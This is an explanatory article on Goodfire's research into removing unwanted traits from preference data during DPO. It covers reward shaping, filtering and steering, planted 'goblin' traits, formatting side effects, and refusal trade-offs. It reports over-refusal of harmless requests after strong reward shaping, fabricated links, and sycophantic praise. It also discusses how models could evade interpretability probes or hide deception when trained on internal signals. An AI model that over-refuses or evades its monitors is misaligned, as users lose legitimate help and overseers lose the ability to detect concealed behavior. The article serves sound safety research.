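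They compare this fix to a 2024 method by Ryan Park and colleagues, who corrected the DPO loss for length so that models wouldn't become wordy. A score computed from the model's activations lets a developer apply the same kind of correction to concepts that no simple program can measure.

The developer can also restrict the offset to one topic. To make a model's creative writing more poetic, Bhalla and colleagues applied the offset to about 6,400 pairs whose chosen responses were creative writing and set it to zero for all other pairs.

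### A worked example for refusals

For refusals, Bhalla and colleagues reused the scores from the refusal direction, standardized so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

Take a pair like the one about the rogue AI and the dealer. Suppose the chosen response complies and scores −1, the rejected response refuses and scores +1, and $\lambda$ is −2. The offset is

$$-2 \times \big[(-1) - (+1)\big] = +4$$

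At the start of training both log-ratios are zero, so the pair's weight depends only on the offset. The weight is $\sigma(-4)$, or about 0.018, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. The pair still pushes the model toward compliance, but at first only about 1/28 as strongly.

Now suppose the labels are the other way around, so that the chosen response is the refusal. The offset becomes −4 and the initial weight $\sigma(4)$, or about 0.982. The model learns to refuse from this pair with almost twice the usual force. For the same two scores, the values of $\lambda$ that Bhalla and colleagues tried on the two smallest models give these initial weights:

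| $\lambda$ | Chosen response complies | Chosen response refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| −2 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| −5 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |

The offset also stays in the loss for the whole run. In ordinary DPO, a pair's weight falls to 0.018 once the model's implicit reward for the chosen response exceeds that for the rejected one by 4. With an offset of −4, the weight at that point is still 0.5, so the pair continues to train the model toward refusal long after its effect in ordinary DPO would have become small.

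Filtering out the pair that favors compliance reduces its weight to zero, which is hardly different from 0.018, but the pair that favors refusal keeps its ordinary weight of 0.5. Bhalla and colleagues therefore conclude that filtering can only stop a behavior from being learned, while reward shaping can also strengthen the opposite behavior. Filtering can still strengthen refusals indirectly, by removing the pairs that opposed them, but it can't give the remaining pairs more weight. All four of their models gave fewer harmful responses after training on filtered data than before DPO, although the difference for Llama 3.1 8B was only 0.1 percentage points.

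Shaping can make a model more inclined to refuse than it was before training, even when most labels favor compliance. Suppose 100 pairs concern similar requests, and the labels favor compliance in 90 of them and refusal in 10. The scores are again −1 for compliance and +1 for refusal. With $\beta = 1$ and enough training, ordinary DPO would cut the odds of refusing rather than complying to a ninth of their starting value. With $\lambda = -2$, the same labels would instead raise those odds about sixfold.

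This worked only because 10 of the 100 pairs favored refusal. Reward shaping can make a weak training signal much stronger, but it can't create one that is missing from the data, because the offset changes how strongly each pair pushes the model and never the direction. If all 100 labels favored compliance, no value of $\lambda$ would teach the model to refuse.

Because the score doesn't indicate whether a refusal is appropriate, a large negative $\lambda$ may also teach the model to refuse harmless requests.

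### What Goodfire adds

Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers proposed versions of these methods. The paper's theoretical contribution is to describe all of them as ways of removing a concept from the reward. This helps a developer see that adding an instruction and adding a vector serve the same purpose, and that both can be reversed to strengthen a trait.

All four fixes remove the same term in theory, so the theory doesn't predict which will work best. Their results nevertheless differed considerably. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this may be because a model can learn to bypass a steering vector applied at a particular layer, whereas changing the loss doesn't specify how the model must account for the preference. They also found that changing the data or the loss disrupted the standard training setup least.

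Bhalla and colleagues' more useful contribution may be testing the fixes on Dolci, a dataset that teaches many skills at once and picked up many of its unwanted traits by accident. Most earlier studies used small, narrow datasets in which researchers had deliberately tied an unwanted trait to a wanted one.

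## Do the fixes remove only the behavior they target?

In theory, a developer can subtract one concept from the reward without affecting the others, as long as it is independent of them. Bhalla and colleagues tested this on traits they planted in Ai2's data and on formatting habits that models already learned from it. They could make the planted traits much rarer, but when they targeted one formatting habit, the others usually declined too.

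### OpenAI's goblins

The best-known planted trait, mentioning goblins, imitates a habit that OpenAI's models developed by accident. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company later noticed that the habit was concentrated among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions.

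During reinforcement learning, OpenAI had used a reward to encourage the nerdy, playful style. Its staff compared outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't, much as Goodfire compares chosen and rejected responses. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward favored the outputs that mentioned the creatures.

The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. Some of the model's outputs then ended up in later supervised fine-tuning data, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had begun training by then, so the company added an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding agent, Codex.

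Even this word filter required some judgment. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so a filter for every animal would also have removed ordinary answers.

### Planting a trait on purpose

Bhalla and colleagues reproduced the symptom in Llama 3.1 8B. They picked 13,680 of Ai2's preference pairs, about 5%, and had GPT-4.1 mini replace both responses in each, writing a chosen response with the trait and a rejected response without it. They also rewrote 87,000 SFT answers to include the trait, because DPO can't easily strengthen something that a model almost never does. Making DPO more aggressive instead, with a lower $\beta$ and a higher learning rate, reduced the model's general abilities.

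They did this for five traits: mentioning goblins, cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, and avoiding a position on contested questions. A language model then judged whether each response showed the trait and had to quote the exact text supporting each positive verdict. With the goblin data, about half of the responses to OLMES tasks mentioned goblins, even though these tasks are mainly math, logic and exam questions.

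Inoculation prompting, activation steering and reward shaping all made the traits much less common, though by amounts that varied by trait. The researchers chart these results without listing the rates, so it is hard to say which of the three worked best. Token filtering was less reliable. It worked well on the goblins but less well on traits that run through a whole answer.

In one of the paper's examples, the researchers asked the overconfident model how polar bears stay warm, and it called them "without question the most perfectly adapted mammals" for extreme cold. If a filter had deleted "without question" from a training answer like this, the model would still have learned to overclaim from the rest of the sentence.

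The way Bhalla and colleagues set the filter's threshold probably made this worse. They scored each response by its highest-scoring token, then chose the threshold that best separated responses with the trait from neutral ones. The separation was almost perfect, with F1 scores between 0.96 and 1.00. (F1 combines the share of flagged responses that have the trait with the share of responses with the trait that are flagged, and 1 is perfect.) But a single word above the threshold is enough to identify an overconfident response, so the same threshold can leave in place most of the words that make it overconfident.

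### What the planted traits can validate

One pair of sample answers appears to show the selective change a developer would want. A user asks the model to explain sarcoidosis, a disease that often affects the lungs, to a five-year-old. The unfixed model compares the lungs to a fluffy pillow in which sneaky goblins make little clumps. After reward shaping, the model still compares the lungs to fluffy pillows but compares the clumps to balls of cotton.

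The researchers scored each model only on its planted trait and on general capability. They didn't measure whether removing goblins also made the model less playful, or removing overconfidence made it vague. The test therefore shows that the fixes can remove a known trait, but provides little evidence that they remove nothing else.

The planted traits were also unusually easy to separate from everything else. The same model wrote both responses in each pair from the same template, so the trait was nearly the only systematic difference between them. OpenAI's goblins, by contrast, came with a playfulness that the company had wanted to encourage. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) points out that when wanted and unwanted behaviors occur together, filtering also removes useful training signal and may leave only a few clean examples.

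Goodfire drew a broader conclusion from the goblin test in its June post, writing that "we can find and fix the bug". The paper documents only the fix, because the researchers built the goblin direction from examples of goblin answers and so already knew what to look for. The resulting classifier recognized goblin answers perfectly in a test on 200 held-out prompts, but that is much easier than discovering an unknown habit in a dataset.

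The paper describes the goblin test before it introduces the two prediction pipelines, and it doesn't report running either pipeline on the goblin data. Goodfire may have done so without reporting it. A proper test would have been simple because, in this rare case, the researchers knew the right answer. They could have asked someone who didn't know about the goblins to run a pipeline on the poisoned dataset, then checked how high it ranked the goblins and how many of the 13,680 planted pairs it found.

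The feature-conditioned pipeline has a 1% threshold, so it could miss two mentions of goblins in a 500-token answer. It also compares each data cluster with the rest, so it could miss the planted pairs if every cluster contained about the same share of them.

### Formatting habits that occur together

Formatting is a harder and more realistic test. DPO on Dolci makes Llama 3.1 8B use more bold text, emojis, horizontal rules, tables and em dashes, and nobody planted these habits. Bhalla and colleagues targeted one format at a time, then measured all five by searching the model's answers to OLMES questions for the relevant characters, so the result didn't depend on a judge's opinion.

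They expressed the effect of a fix as recovery, the share of the increase from DPO that the fix undid:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{p_{\text{DPO}} - p_{\text{fix}}}{p_{\text{DPO}} - p_{\text{SFT}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{SFT}}$ is the share of answers that contain the format before DPO, $p_{\text{DPO}}$ is the share after ordinary DPO, and $p_{\text{fix}}$ is the share after DPO with the fix. For example, if 20% of answers contain bold text before DPO, 60% after ordinary DPO, and 30% after DPO with a fix for bold, the recovery is 30/40, or 75%. A value above 100% means the fix made bold rarer than it was before DPO, and a negative value means the fix made it more common than ordinary DPO.

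That 75% is on-target recovery, because the fix was aimed at bold. Suppose that tables rose from 10% to 30% of answers during ordinary DPO, but only to 15% with the fix for bold. The off-target recovery for tables is also 75%, so the fix removed the same share of the increase in both formats. A perfectly selective fix would have an on-target recovery of 100% and an off-target recovery of zero.

Recovery can make small changes look large. If DPO raises the use of emojis from 1% to 2% of answers, a fix that lowers it by half a percentage point has a recovery of 50%. This could matter here, because answers to math and logic questions may contain few emojis.

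The researchers tested 14 combinations of fixes and ways of detecting a format. Token filtering and reward shaping reduced formatting the most consistently, often to about the level before DPO, and generally with little loss of accuracy on OLMES. The results of both depended heavily on the detector. Token filtering suits formatting, as it does goblins, because a filter can delete the asterisks around a bold phrase and keep the phrase.

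But this ranking uses the average recovery of the formats that each fix did *not* target, so a fix for bold ranks higher if it also reduces tables and emojis. That is useful to a developer who wants plainer answers overall, but for one who wants to remove emojis and keep useful tables, a higher rank can reflect more unwanted changes.

### Why the other formats changed too

Bhalla and colleagues measured on-target and off-target recovery separately and found that the methods generally had strong off-target effects. They attribute this partly to detectors that respond to formatting as a whole. The linear probe, which classifies a token by a weighted sum of its activations, behaved like what they call a "style probe". Using it to filter for one format also removed others.

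The detectors' scores on held-out synthetic examples support this explanation. These are F1 scores for identifying individual tokens:

| Format | Difference of means | Linear probe | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Emoji | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Horizontal rule | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Table | 0.54 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Em dash | 0.41 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The difference of means is the same kind of direction the researchers used for goblins, while an attention probe also takes the preceding tokens into account. They trained the linear probe to distinguish each format from one of the others. A linear probe with a different training objective scored higher on all five formats, between 0.85 and 1.00, but they didn't use it in the final comparison. A better detector might therefore avoid some of the side effects.

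Even a perfect detector would not prevent all side effects, because formats such as bold text and tables occur together in the data. Suppose that of 100 chosen responses, 60 contain both bold text and a table, 20 contain only bold text, and 20 contain only a table. A developer who drops every pair with bold text in the chosen response keeps only 20 of the 80 pairs that encourage tables. The model will then learn to use fewer tables.

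The way the model represents formatting may add to the problem. If it represents the various formats partly as one general tendency to add formatting, weakening the training signal for bold text will weaken that tendency too.

Researchers have found similar side effects with other methods. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), a correction for length, bold text and the number of paragraphs also suppressed unnecessary lists in one model's sample responses, although it didn't target lists. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) reports that inoculation prompting can suppress traits that occur alongside the unwanted one, and that how strongly it does so depends on the training setup.

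### Narrower SAE features

Filtering and reward shaping with SAE features had smaller off-target effects, but they also reduced formatting less overall. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that both results occur because a single feature is often narrower than the concept it represents, which researchers call feature splitting. A feature for bold text is less likely than a general style detector to respond to tables, but it may also miss some kinds of bold text.

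The experiment made this limitation worse by using a single feature for each format instead of a cluster. The features also came from Llama Scope, a different set of SAEs from the one Goodfire used for its predictions. Using all the features for bold text might make the fix stronger while keeping it selective, but the experiment didn't test this.

Some evidence for that idea comes from ordinary steering, outside training. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), combining features with similar representations improved steering. Single features also vary in how selective they are. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses simple statistics about a feature to predict how much steering with it will disturb other features, but the relationship differed between models, so a developer couldn't rely on one rule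 for all of them.

Strength and selectivity also conflict in methods that don't use SAEs, though the trade-off depends partly on the design of the fix. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes training a small add-on network to show only the unwanted trait, attaching it to the model during the main training, and removing it afterwards. The basic version suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but retained less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting or preventative steering. A version that learned when to activate the add-on retained about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly.

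### When fixing one habit strengthens another

A fix can also increase a behavior it doesn't target. *BA-DPO* (2026) examined a dataset of human preferences in which the labels favored longer answers and answers with markdown formatting about equally. The researchers applied R-DPO, a length correction similar to Goodfire's reward shaping. At its published strength, R-DPO shortened the model's answers drastically, to 138 tokens, but raised markdown use above the level produced by ordinary DPO. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) treats this as a general danger of correcting one bias at a time, because the pressure to earn a high reward can shift to another bias.

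The weights in reward shaping can explain both outcomes. Suppose a developer uses reward shaping to discourage bold text. In one preference pair, the chosen response has bold text and a table, and the rejected response has neither. If the offset is 2, the pair's initial weight falls from 0.5 to 0.12, so the model learns less about tables as well. In another pair, the chosen response has a table but no bold text, and the rejected response has bold text but no table. With an offset of −2, this pair's weight rises to 0.88, so the model learns more about tables.

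Whether tables become rarer or more common then depends largely on which kind of pair dominates the dataset. In Dolci, different formats probably usually appear together in the chosen response, which would explain why they declined together. A developer using another dataset could see the opposite, and would have to measure related behaviors as well as the targeted one to find out.

### Concepts inside other concepts

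The formatting results show that the independence assumption fails in an ordinary case. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that future fixes should account for how concepts nest. In their example, the formatting typical of AI assistants includes markdown, which in turn includes tables, horizontal rules, bold text and emojis. A developer could then discourage the whole group, remove one member and keep the rest, or strengthen one while holding back the others. With flattery, for instance, a developer might want the model to stop accepting users' false premises but remain polite.

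They suggest several ways to do this, such as combining SAE features into concepts of different breadth, or explicitly modeling how one concept depends on another. They also suggest removing the broader concept from the score for the narrower one. A simple way to do that would be to take the direction for bold text and subtract the part that points toward formatting in general:

$$v' = v_{\text{bold}} - (v_{\text{bold}} \cdot v_{\text{style}})\,v_{\text{style}}$$

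where $v_{\text{style}}$ has length one. Suppose $v_{\text{bold}}$ also has length one and its dot product with $v_{\text{style}}$ is 0.8. An answer full of tables but without bold text might lie 5 units along the style direction and have no component specific to bold. It would score 4 on the original direction and 0 on the corrected one.

This would make the detector more selective, but it wouldn't separate bold text from tables in the training data. If the two nearly always appear in the same chosen responses, giving those pairs less weight will still reduce what the model learns about both. Bhalla and colleagues leave the proposal to future work.

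A simple hierarchy may not be enough either, because some habits belong to more than one group. Emojis, for example, are part of both formatting and a cheerful tone. If a developer wants plain formatting and a warm tone, the structure has to link emojis to both groups, and the developer still has to decide whether to keep them.

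## Did the fixes restore refusals and keep the capability gains?

After DPO with reward shaping, all four models gave fewer harmful responses than before DPO and kept most of their capability gains, but three of the four also refused more harmless requests. Filtering out the 5% of preference pairs that most strongly favored compliance usually reduced harmful responses less than reward shaping did, but the models still answered at least 93% of harmless requests.

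Bhalla and colleagues report the best setting they tried for each fix:

| Model | Training | Safety score | Harmful responses | Benign compliance | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before DPO | 0.849 | 15.7% | 88.8% | 0.404 |
| | Ordinary DPO | 0.758 | 21.7% | 98.8% | 0.434 |
| | Steering on chosen (α = −5, 10% of pairs) | 0.914 | 5.9% | 82.0% | 0.428 |
| | Filtering (5%) | 0.835 | 15.6% | 96.0% | 0.429 |
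| | Reward shaping (λ = −5) | 0.917 | 4.0% | 84.4% | 0.425 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Before DPO | 0.874 | 12.0% | 89.6% | 0.541 |
| | Ordinary DPO | 0.830 | 13.2% | 98.0% | 0.629 |
| | Steering on chosen (α = −20, 3% of pairs) | 0.881 | 9.4% | 91.6% | 0.627 |
| | Filtering (5%) | 0.902 | 5.8% | 93.2% | 0.633 |
| | Reward shaping (λ = −5) | 0.947 | 1.4% | 80.4% | 0.640 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Before DPO | 0.904 | 9.0% | 90.0% | 0.588 |
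| | Ordinary DPO | 0.815 | 14.3% | 100% | 0.698 |
| | Steering on chosen (α = −20, 5% of pairs) | 0.851 | 11.6% | 99.6% | 0.701 |
| | Filtering (5%) | 0.908 | 5.1% | 97.6% | 0.688 |
| | Reward shaping (λ = −2) | 0.924 | 3.4% | 96.4% | 0.689 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Tülu 3) | Before DPO | 0.911 | 7.4% | 88.4% | 0.507 |
| | Ordinary DPO | 0.775 | 19.7% | 97.6% | 0.623 |
| | Steering on chosen (α = −10, 5% of pairs) | 0.779 | 17.9% | 98.4% | 0.629 |
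| | Steering on rejected (α = −10, 5% of pairs) | 0.864 | 8.8% | 98.8% | 0.624 |
| | Filtering (5%) | 0.917 | 5.0% | 94.0% | 0.622 |
| | Reward shaping (λ = −2) | 0.957 | 0.3% | 85.6% | 0.631 |

Here α is the steering strength, and negative values point away from refusal. A more negative λ makes reward shaping favor refusals more strongly.

Inoculation prompting is missing because Bhalla and colleagues got no consistent improvement from it, and often none. They don't explain why, but the SFT models may have already learned to refuse harmful requests even when a prompt urges them to comply, in which case an added instruction would have little effect.

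### The two Olmo models

On Olmo 3 7B, reward shaping cut harmful responses from 13.2% to 1.4%. The capability score was 0.640, slightly higher than the 0.629 after ordinary DPO. But benign compliance fell from 98.0% to 80.4%, below the 89.6% the model had before DPO. Every benign-compliance figure in the results is a multiple of 0.4 percentage points, which suggests that the test has 250 prompts. If so, the model refused 26 harmless requests before DPO, 5 after ordinary DPO, and 49 after DPO with reward shaping.

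Benign compliance fell much less on Olmo 3.1 32B, from 100% to 96.4%, or 9 refusals in 250, while harmful responses fell from 14.3% to 3.4%. A larger model may be better at distinguishing harmful requests from ones that only look harmful. But the researchers also used a weaker setting on this model, with a λ of −2 instead of −5, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of strength. Neither a large model nor a weaker setting guarantees a small drop in benign compliance. It fell from 97.6% to 85.6% on the 70B model, which also had a λ of −2, though that model trained on different preference data.

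Filtering was a milder trade on both Olmo models. How good a trade it is depends on how many of the requests a model receives are harmful. Suppose a model gets 1,000 suspicious-looking requests, of which 100 are harmful and 900 are not. If the benchmark rates applied to them, the results would be roughly as follows:

| Training | 7B: harmful responses | 7B: harmless requests refused | 32B: harmful responses | 32B: harmless requests refused |
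|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 13 | 18 | 14 | 0 |
| Filtering | 6 | 61 | 5 | 22 |
| Reward shaping | 1 | 176 | 3 | 32 |

On the 7B model, filtering adds about six needless refusals for every harmful response it prevents. Switching from filtering to reward shaping adds about 26 for each further harmful response prevented. On the 32B model, the corresponding numbers are about two and six. Ordinary users would see far fewer needless refusals, because the harmless prompts in the benchmark imitate jailbreaks. Even so, a developer would prefer reward shaping at this strength for the 7B model only if they considered a harmful response far worse than a needless refusal.

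Bhalla and colleagues describe λ as a knob that lets a developer choose a point on the frontier between safety and usefulness. Their chart of that frontier plots refusals of harmful requests against capability and leaves out compliance with benign requests. Strong reward shaping therefore appears to have almost no downside on the chart, because its main downside is lower benign compliance.

### Was it a Pareto improvement?

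Goodfire wrote in its June post that debugging the data turns the trade-off between performance and safety into a "Pareto improvement". A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes something better and nothing worse. Whether the fixes qualify depends on what one measures and which model one compares them with. This table lists the models for which each fix was a Pareto improvement on all four measures:

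| Fix | Compared with before DPO | Compared with ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Both Olmo models, Llama 3.1 70B | None |
| Reward shaping | Olmo 3.1 32B | None |
| Steering on chosen responses | Olmo 3 7B | Llama 3.1 70B |
| Steering on rejected responses (results for 70B only) | None | Llama 3.1 70B |

Goodfire seems to be comparing with the model before DPO, since it asks whether a developer should accept better benchmark scores at the expense of safety. It also writes of training on "the debugged dataset", which fits filtering best, because reward shaping doesn't change the dataset. On this reading, the phrase is fair for three of the four models. The exception is Llama 3.1 8B, whose safety score was 0.849 before DPO and 0.835 after filtering.

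Filtering and reward shaping always reduced benign compliance compared with ordinary DPO, so neither was a Pareto improvement for any model. Steering on rejected responses, however, improved all four measures on the 70B model. It cut harmful responses from 19.7% to 8.8%, still above the 7.4% before DPO.

Bhalla and colleagues write that reward shaping is the only method that fairly consistently produces a high refusal rate on harmful requests and a low one on harmless requests. That conclusion is harder to defend, because their results on harmless requests favor filtering. After filtering, every model answered more harmless requests than before DPO, whereas after reward shaping only the 32B model did.

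The safety score can't replace benign compliance, because it hardly penalizes needless refusals. Only one of its five benchmarks, XSTest, includes harmless requests. If these make up half of XSTest, a model that refused everything would score 0.5 there and 1 on the other four, for an average of 0.9. That is higher than Olmo 3 7B scored before or after ordinary DPO. The reward-shaped Olmo 3 7B wasn't refusing everything, because it must have scored at least 0.735 on XSTest to reach its average of 0.947.

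The capability scores largely support Goodfire's other claim, that the fixes give "a similar performance boost as naive DPO". On the Olmo models and the 70B model, filtering and reward shaping kept at least 90% of the gain from DPO. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 0.030 from DPO, and it kept 83% of that with filtering and 70% with reward shaping.

But the score covers only part of what DPO improves. Fourteen of its 17 tasks come from one math benchmark and one collection of exam questions. None of the 17 test conversation, where Olmo also improved a great deal during DPO. A model could become overcautious in chat and still solve algebra problems as well as before, so these results don't show whether the fixes preserved the gains in chat.

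### How the researchers chose the settings

On each of the two smallest models, Bhalla and colleagues tried 12 settings for steering, three for filtering and four for reward shaping. They don't say how they judged which setting was best, and they don't mention using a separate set of prompts to choose it or repeating any runs. They presumably chose the settings on the same benchmarks they report.

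Choosing this way makes every fix look somewhat better than it is, and it favors steering most because steering had the most attempts. Suppose that luck typically changes a run's harmful-response rate by one percentage point. The luckiest of 12 equally good settings would then look about 1.6 points better than it is, compared with about 0.8 for the luckiest of three. An effect of that size can't explain a fall from 13.2% to 1.4%, but it could explain smaller differences, such as the 1.9 points between steering and reward shaping on Llama 3.1 8B. The slightly higher capability of the reward-shaped Olmo 3 7B could also be luck.

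The results for the larger models are less vulnerable to this problem because the researchers tried only one setting per fix on Olmo 3.1 32B and varied only the steering strength on the 70B model. Harmful responses fell sharply in these models too, which is good evidence that filtering and reward shaping work.

The "best" settings were probably the safest ones, since the reported settings for filtering and reward shaping on the two smallest models were the strongest tried. A developer who also wanted the model to answer harmless requests might have picked a λ of −1 or −2 for Olmo 3 7B, but the paper reports compliance with harmless requests only for the best settings.

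### Why steering on the chosen response worked poorly

Steering on chosen responses nearly matched reward shaping on Llama 3.1 8B, but on the 70B model it reduced harmful responses only from 19.7% to 17.9%. Steering on rejected responses, with the same strength and share of pairs, reduced them to 8.8%.

To find out why, Bhalla and colleagues tested what training had done to the refusal direction. They used 800 of 1,000 prompts labeled harmful or harmless to compute a new refusal direction for each trained model. They then steered the models at various strengths as they answered the other 200 prompts. WildGuard, a safety classifier, labeled whether each answer was a refusal and whether it was harmful. Plotting the refusal rate against the steering strength gives a dose-response curve.

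They ran this test on each model twice, first with the direction from the SFT model and then with a new direction computed from the model itself. If the old direction no longer works, the model may represent refusal along a different one. For example, if training had rotated the direction by 60 degrees, the old direction would have half its former effect, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, but a newly computed one would have the full effect. If the new direction is also weak, the model has become harder to steer.

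In most cases, the curves for the two directions were similar after ordinary DPO, filtering, reward shaping and steering on rejected responses. After steering on chosen responses, both directions had less effect than before. The drop was smaller with the new direction, so training had probably rotated the direction somewhat as well as weakening it. The weakening appeared when the researchers steered the model toward compliance, as they had during training.

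Suppose a model refuses a request 88% of the time, which is log-odds of about 2. Steering that lowers the log-odds by 4 would reduce the refusal rate to 12%. If the vector lost half its effect, the same steering would lower the log-odds by only 2, and the model would still refuse half the time.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model learned to bypass the vector because the data trained it toward the opposite of what they wanted. The DPO loss may explain how. A strong push on the activations can disrupt a model's writing and make even a compliant response less likely. Suppose the push lowers the log-probability of any response by 3, with $\beta = 1$. If the researchers steer on the chosen response, the pair's initial weight rises from 0.5 to 0.95. Training then strongly favors changes that make the chosen response likely again despite the vector, and one way to do that is to make the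 model less sensitive to the vector.

If the researchers steer on the rejected response, the same drop in log-probability reduces the pair's weight to 0.05, so training does little to make the model counteract the vector. They could test this explanation by measuring how much the vector changes each response's probability before training.

### The case against training on internal signals

A weaker refusal direction is a problem for inspecting models as well as steering them. Many AI safety researchers hope to inspect the internals of finished models for signs of deception or other dangerous behavior, and some argue that developers should never use the same signals in training.

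Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, stated the objection in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Suppose a developer penalizes a model during training whenever a probe detects deception in its activations. The model can avoid the penalty by ceasing to deceive or by representing deception in a form the probe doesn't detect. Training rewards both equally, and in the second case the developer has lost the means of noticing the deception. In 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz named this kind of training the "Most Forbidden Technique" and argued that developers should train only on a model's final outputs.

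A commenter on a 2026 post about the dispute argued that a developer who trains on a model's behavior can still check its written reasoning and then its internals, while one who trains on the internals has nothing further to check. If the bad behavior seems to disappear after training on the internals, it may only have become harder to see. The commenter also expects AI companies to assume that a useful technique is harmless until someone proves otherwise, which the commenter considers backwards.

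### Goodfire's reply and the defenses on LessWrong

Goodfire addressed the objection in February 2026, four months before it published the data-debugging work. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire co-founder Thomas McGrath concedes that a model will learn to fool a probe if developers train through it in the obvious way, but argues that fairly simple changes prevent this. In Goodfire's work on hallucinations, the probe supplied a reward for reinforcement learning but ran on a frozen copy of the model. According to McGrath, this kept working over billions of tokens of training, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

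He calls the general principle "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how to change a model's parameters. He says that removing a concept's direction from each training update fails, because if the data requires the concept, the model eventually learns another way to express it.

McGrath also suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. Training tools run constantly, so they need to use little compute, but a developer can do a slow, thorough inspection before release. He acknowledges that this is hypothetical and would need extensive testing. The most successful tools so far also share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so a model that learned to evade one might evade others.

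Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, defended the research without endorsing its use in frontier models. Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) argues that all training optimizes an imperfect proxy for good behavior, and that only experiments can show whether internals are a worse proxy than outputs. Training generally takes the easiest path. If the model can fit the data by learning something harmless, an intervention only needs to be robust enough that evading it is harder. But if the model can do well on the task only by evading the intervention, the intervention has to be very robust.

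Nanda is more worried about methods that keep retraining the probe as the model changes. A model that has evaded one frozen probe may still be readable with a new one, but repeated retraining puts pressure on the model to become unreadable by any probe. He also doubts that the critics have as much to lose as they think, since he doesn't yet trust any lie detector for language models.

Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) gives Goodfire much less support. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz are right about straightforward uses of such training on language models. He defends a brain-like design that keeps beliefs and desires separate, so the interpretability signal changes the system's desires but can't directly change the beliefs it is read from. Language models have no such separation. Byrnes later added in a footnote that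 even in his design, a system that happened to deceive without triggering the detector could learn to do so again.

### What the dose-response tests settle

Much of the dispute concerns training in which a model can influence the signal that judges it. Goodfire's refusal fixes differ in this respect:

| Use of the internal signal | How the model in training could undermine it |
|---|---|
| Penalty from a probe on the model itself | By changing its activations |
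| Reward from a probe on a frozen copy | By writing text that misleads the probe |
| Filtering or reward shaping with stored scores | It can't change the scores |
| Steering vector | By changing how it responds to the vector |

For filtering and reward shaping, Bhalla and colleagues stored the frozen SFT model's scores for the dataset's responses before DPO began. Nothing the model learned during DPO could change those scores, so training could not reward it for hiding refusal from the detector, which is the usual argument for why training corrupts a detector. With steering, the vector was part of the model's computation during training, and chosen-side steering was the only method that damaged the refusal direction.

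The tests support this distinction and are evidence against the rule that using an internal signal in training always spoils the signal. They also support the critics on one point, because a plausible method did weaken the signal. The researchers noticed this only because the method worked poorly and they looked for the reason.

Nanda doesn't expect companies to use model internals in frontier training soon, because changing their training software would be so troublesome. One commenter disagrees and estimates that the work would take a few days. Reward shaping with stored scores would probably be easier still, since the training software needs only one extra number for each pair. Companies may therefore adopt this method first, and it is also the safest of these methods.

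The tests measured whether adding the refusal direction still changes a model's behavior, but not whether the direction can still be used to detect what the model is about to do from its activations. A direction could keep working for steering while becoming less reliable for detection. The tests also covered only one direction after a single round of DPO. The results may not carry over to reinforcement learning, which can run much longer and in which the model writes the responses that the detector scores.

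Refusal is also an easy case, because anyone can see whether a model has refused. The critics worry mainly about behavior that a model might conceal, such as deception. To address that worry, researchers would have to train on one detector of such behavior and then check whether a second detector, kept out of training, still caught the behavior.

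## Why did some behaviors persist after their examples were removed?

Removing the pairs that discouraged refusals worked well for harmful requests, probably because the models had already learned to refuse most of them before DPO. The fixes did much less for four narrower behaviors in Dolci. The best fix Bhalla and colleagues found for each undid 7% to 44% of the increase from DPO, and three of the four improvements could have been due to chance. Goodfire had predicted the behaviors correctly and found examples that encouraged them, but those examples were evidently not the only cause.

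### The four behaviors

Bhalla and colleagues found all four with the prompt-conditioned pipeline, which looks for response habits that the labels favor for one kind of prompt.

When people ask for resources on a sensitive topic, a model trained on Dolci gives them many more links than it did before DPO. Researchers at Goodfire checked the links by hand and found that the model had made up almost all of them. They think the model learned what a helpful answer looks like, including its authoritative links, but not how to help. Ai2's labels could easily have encouraged this, because for many pairs nobody compared the two responses, and a language model that judges responses usually can't tell whether a web address exists.

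After DPO, the model also began to praise people for pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics, such as (to invent an example) whether time is friction between parallel universes. It had previously answered such questions neutrally and factually.

The strangest behavior concerns fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills nearby fish. In these preference pairs, the chosen response describes the scene in vivid detail and the rejected one politely declines. Goodfire calls the cluster "very unwelcome", and Ai2's staff almost certainly didn't intend it. But the stories seem harmless, and developers usually want a model to stop refusing harmless requests, so some might not consider this a fault.

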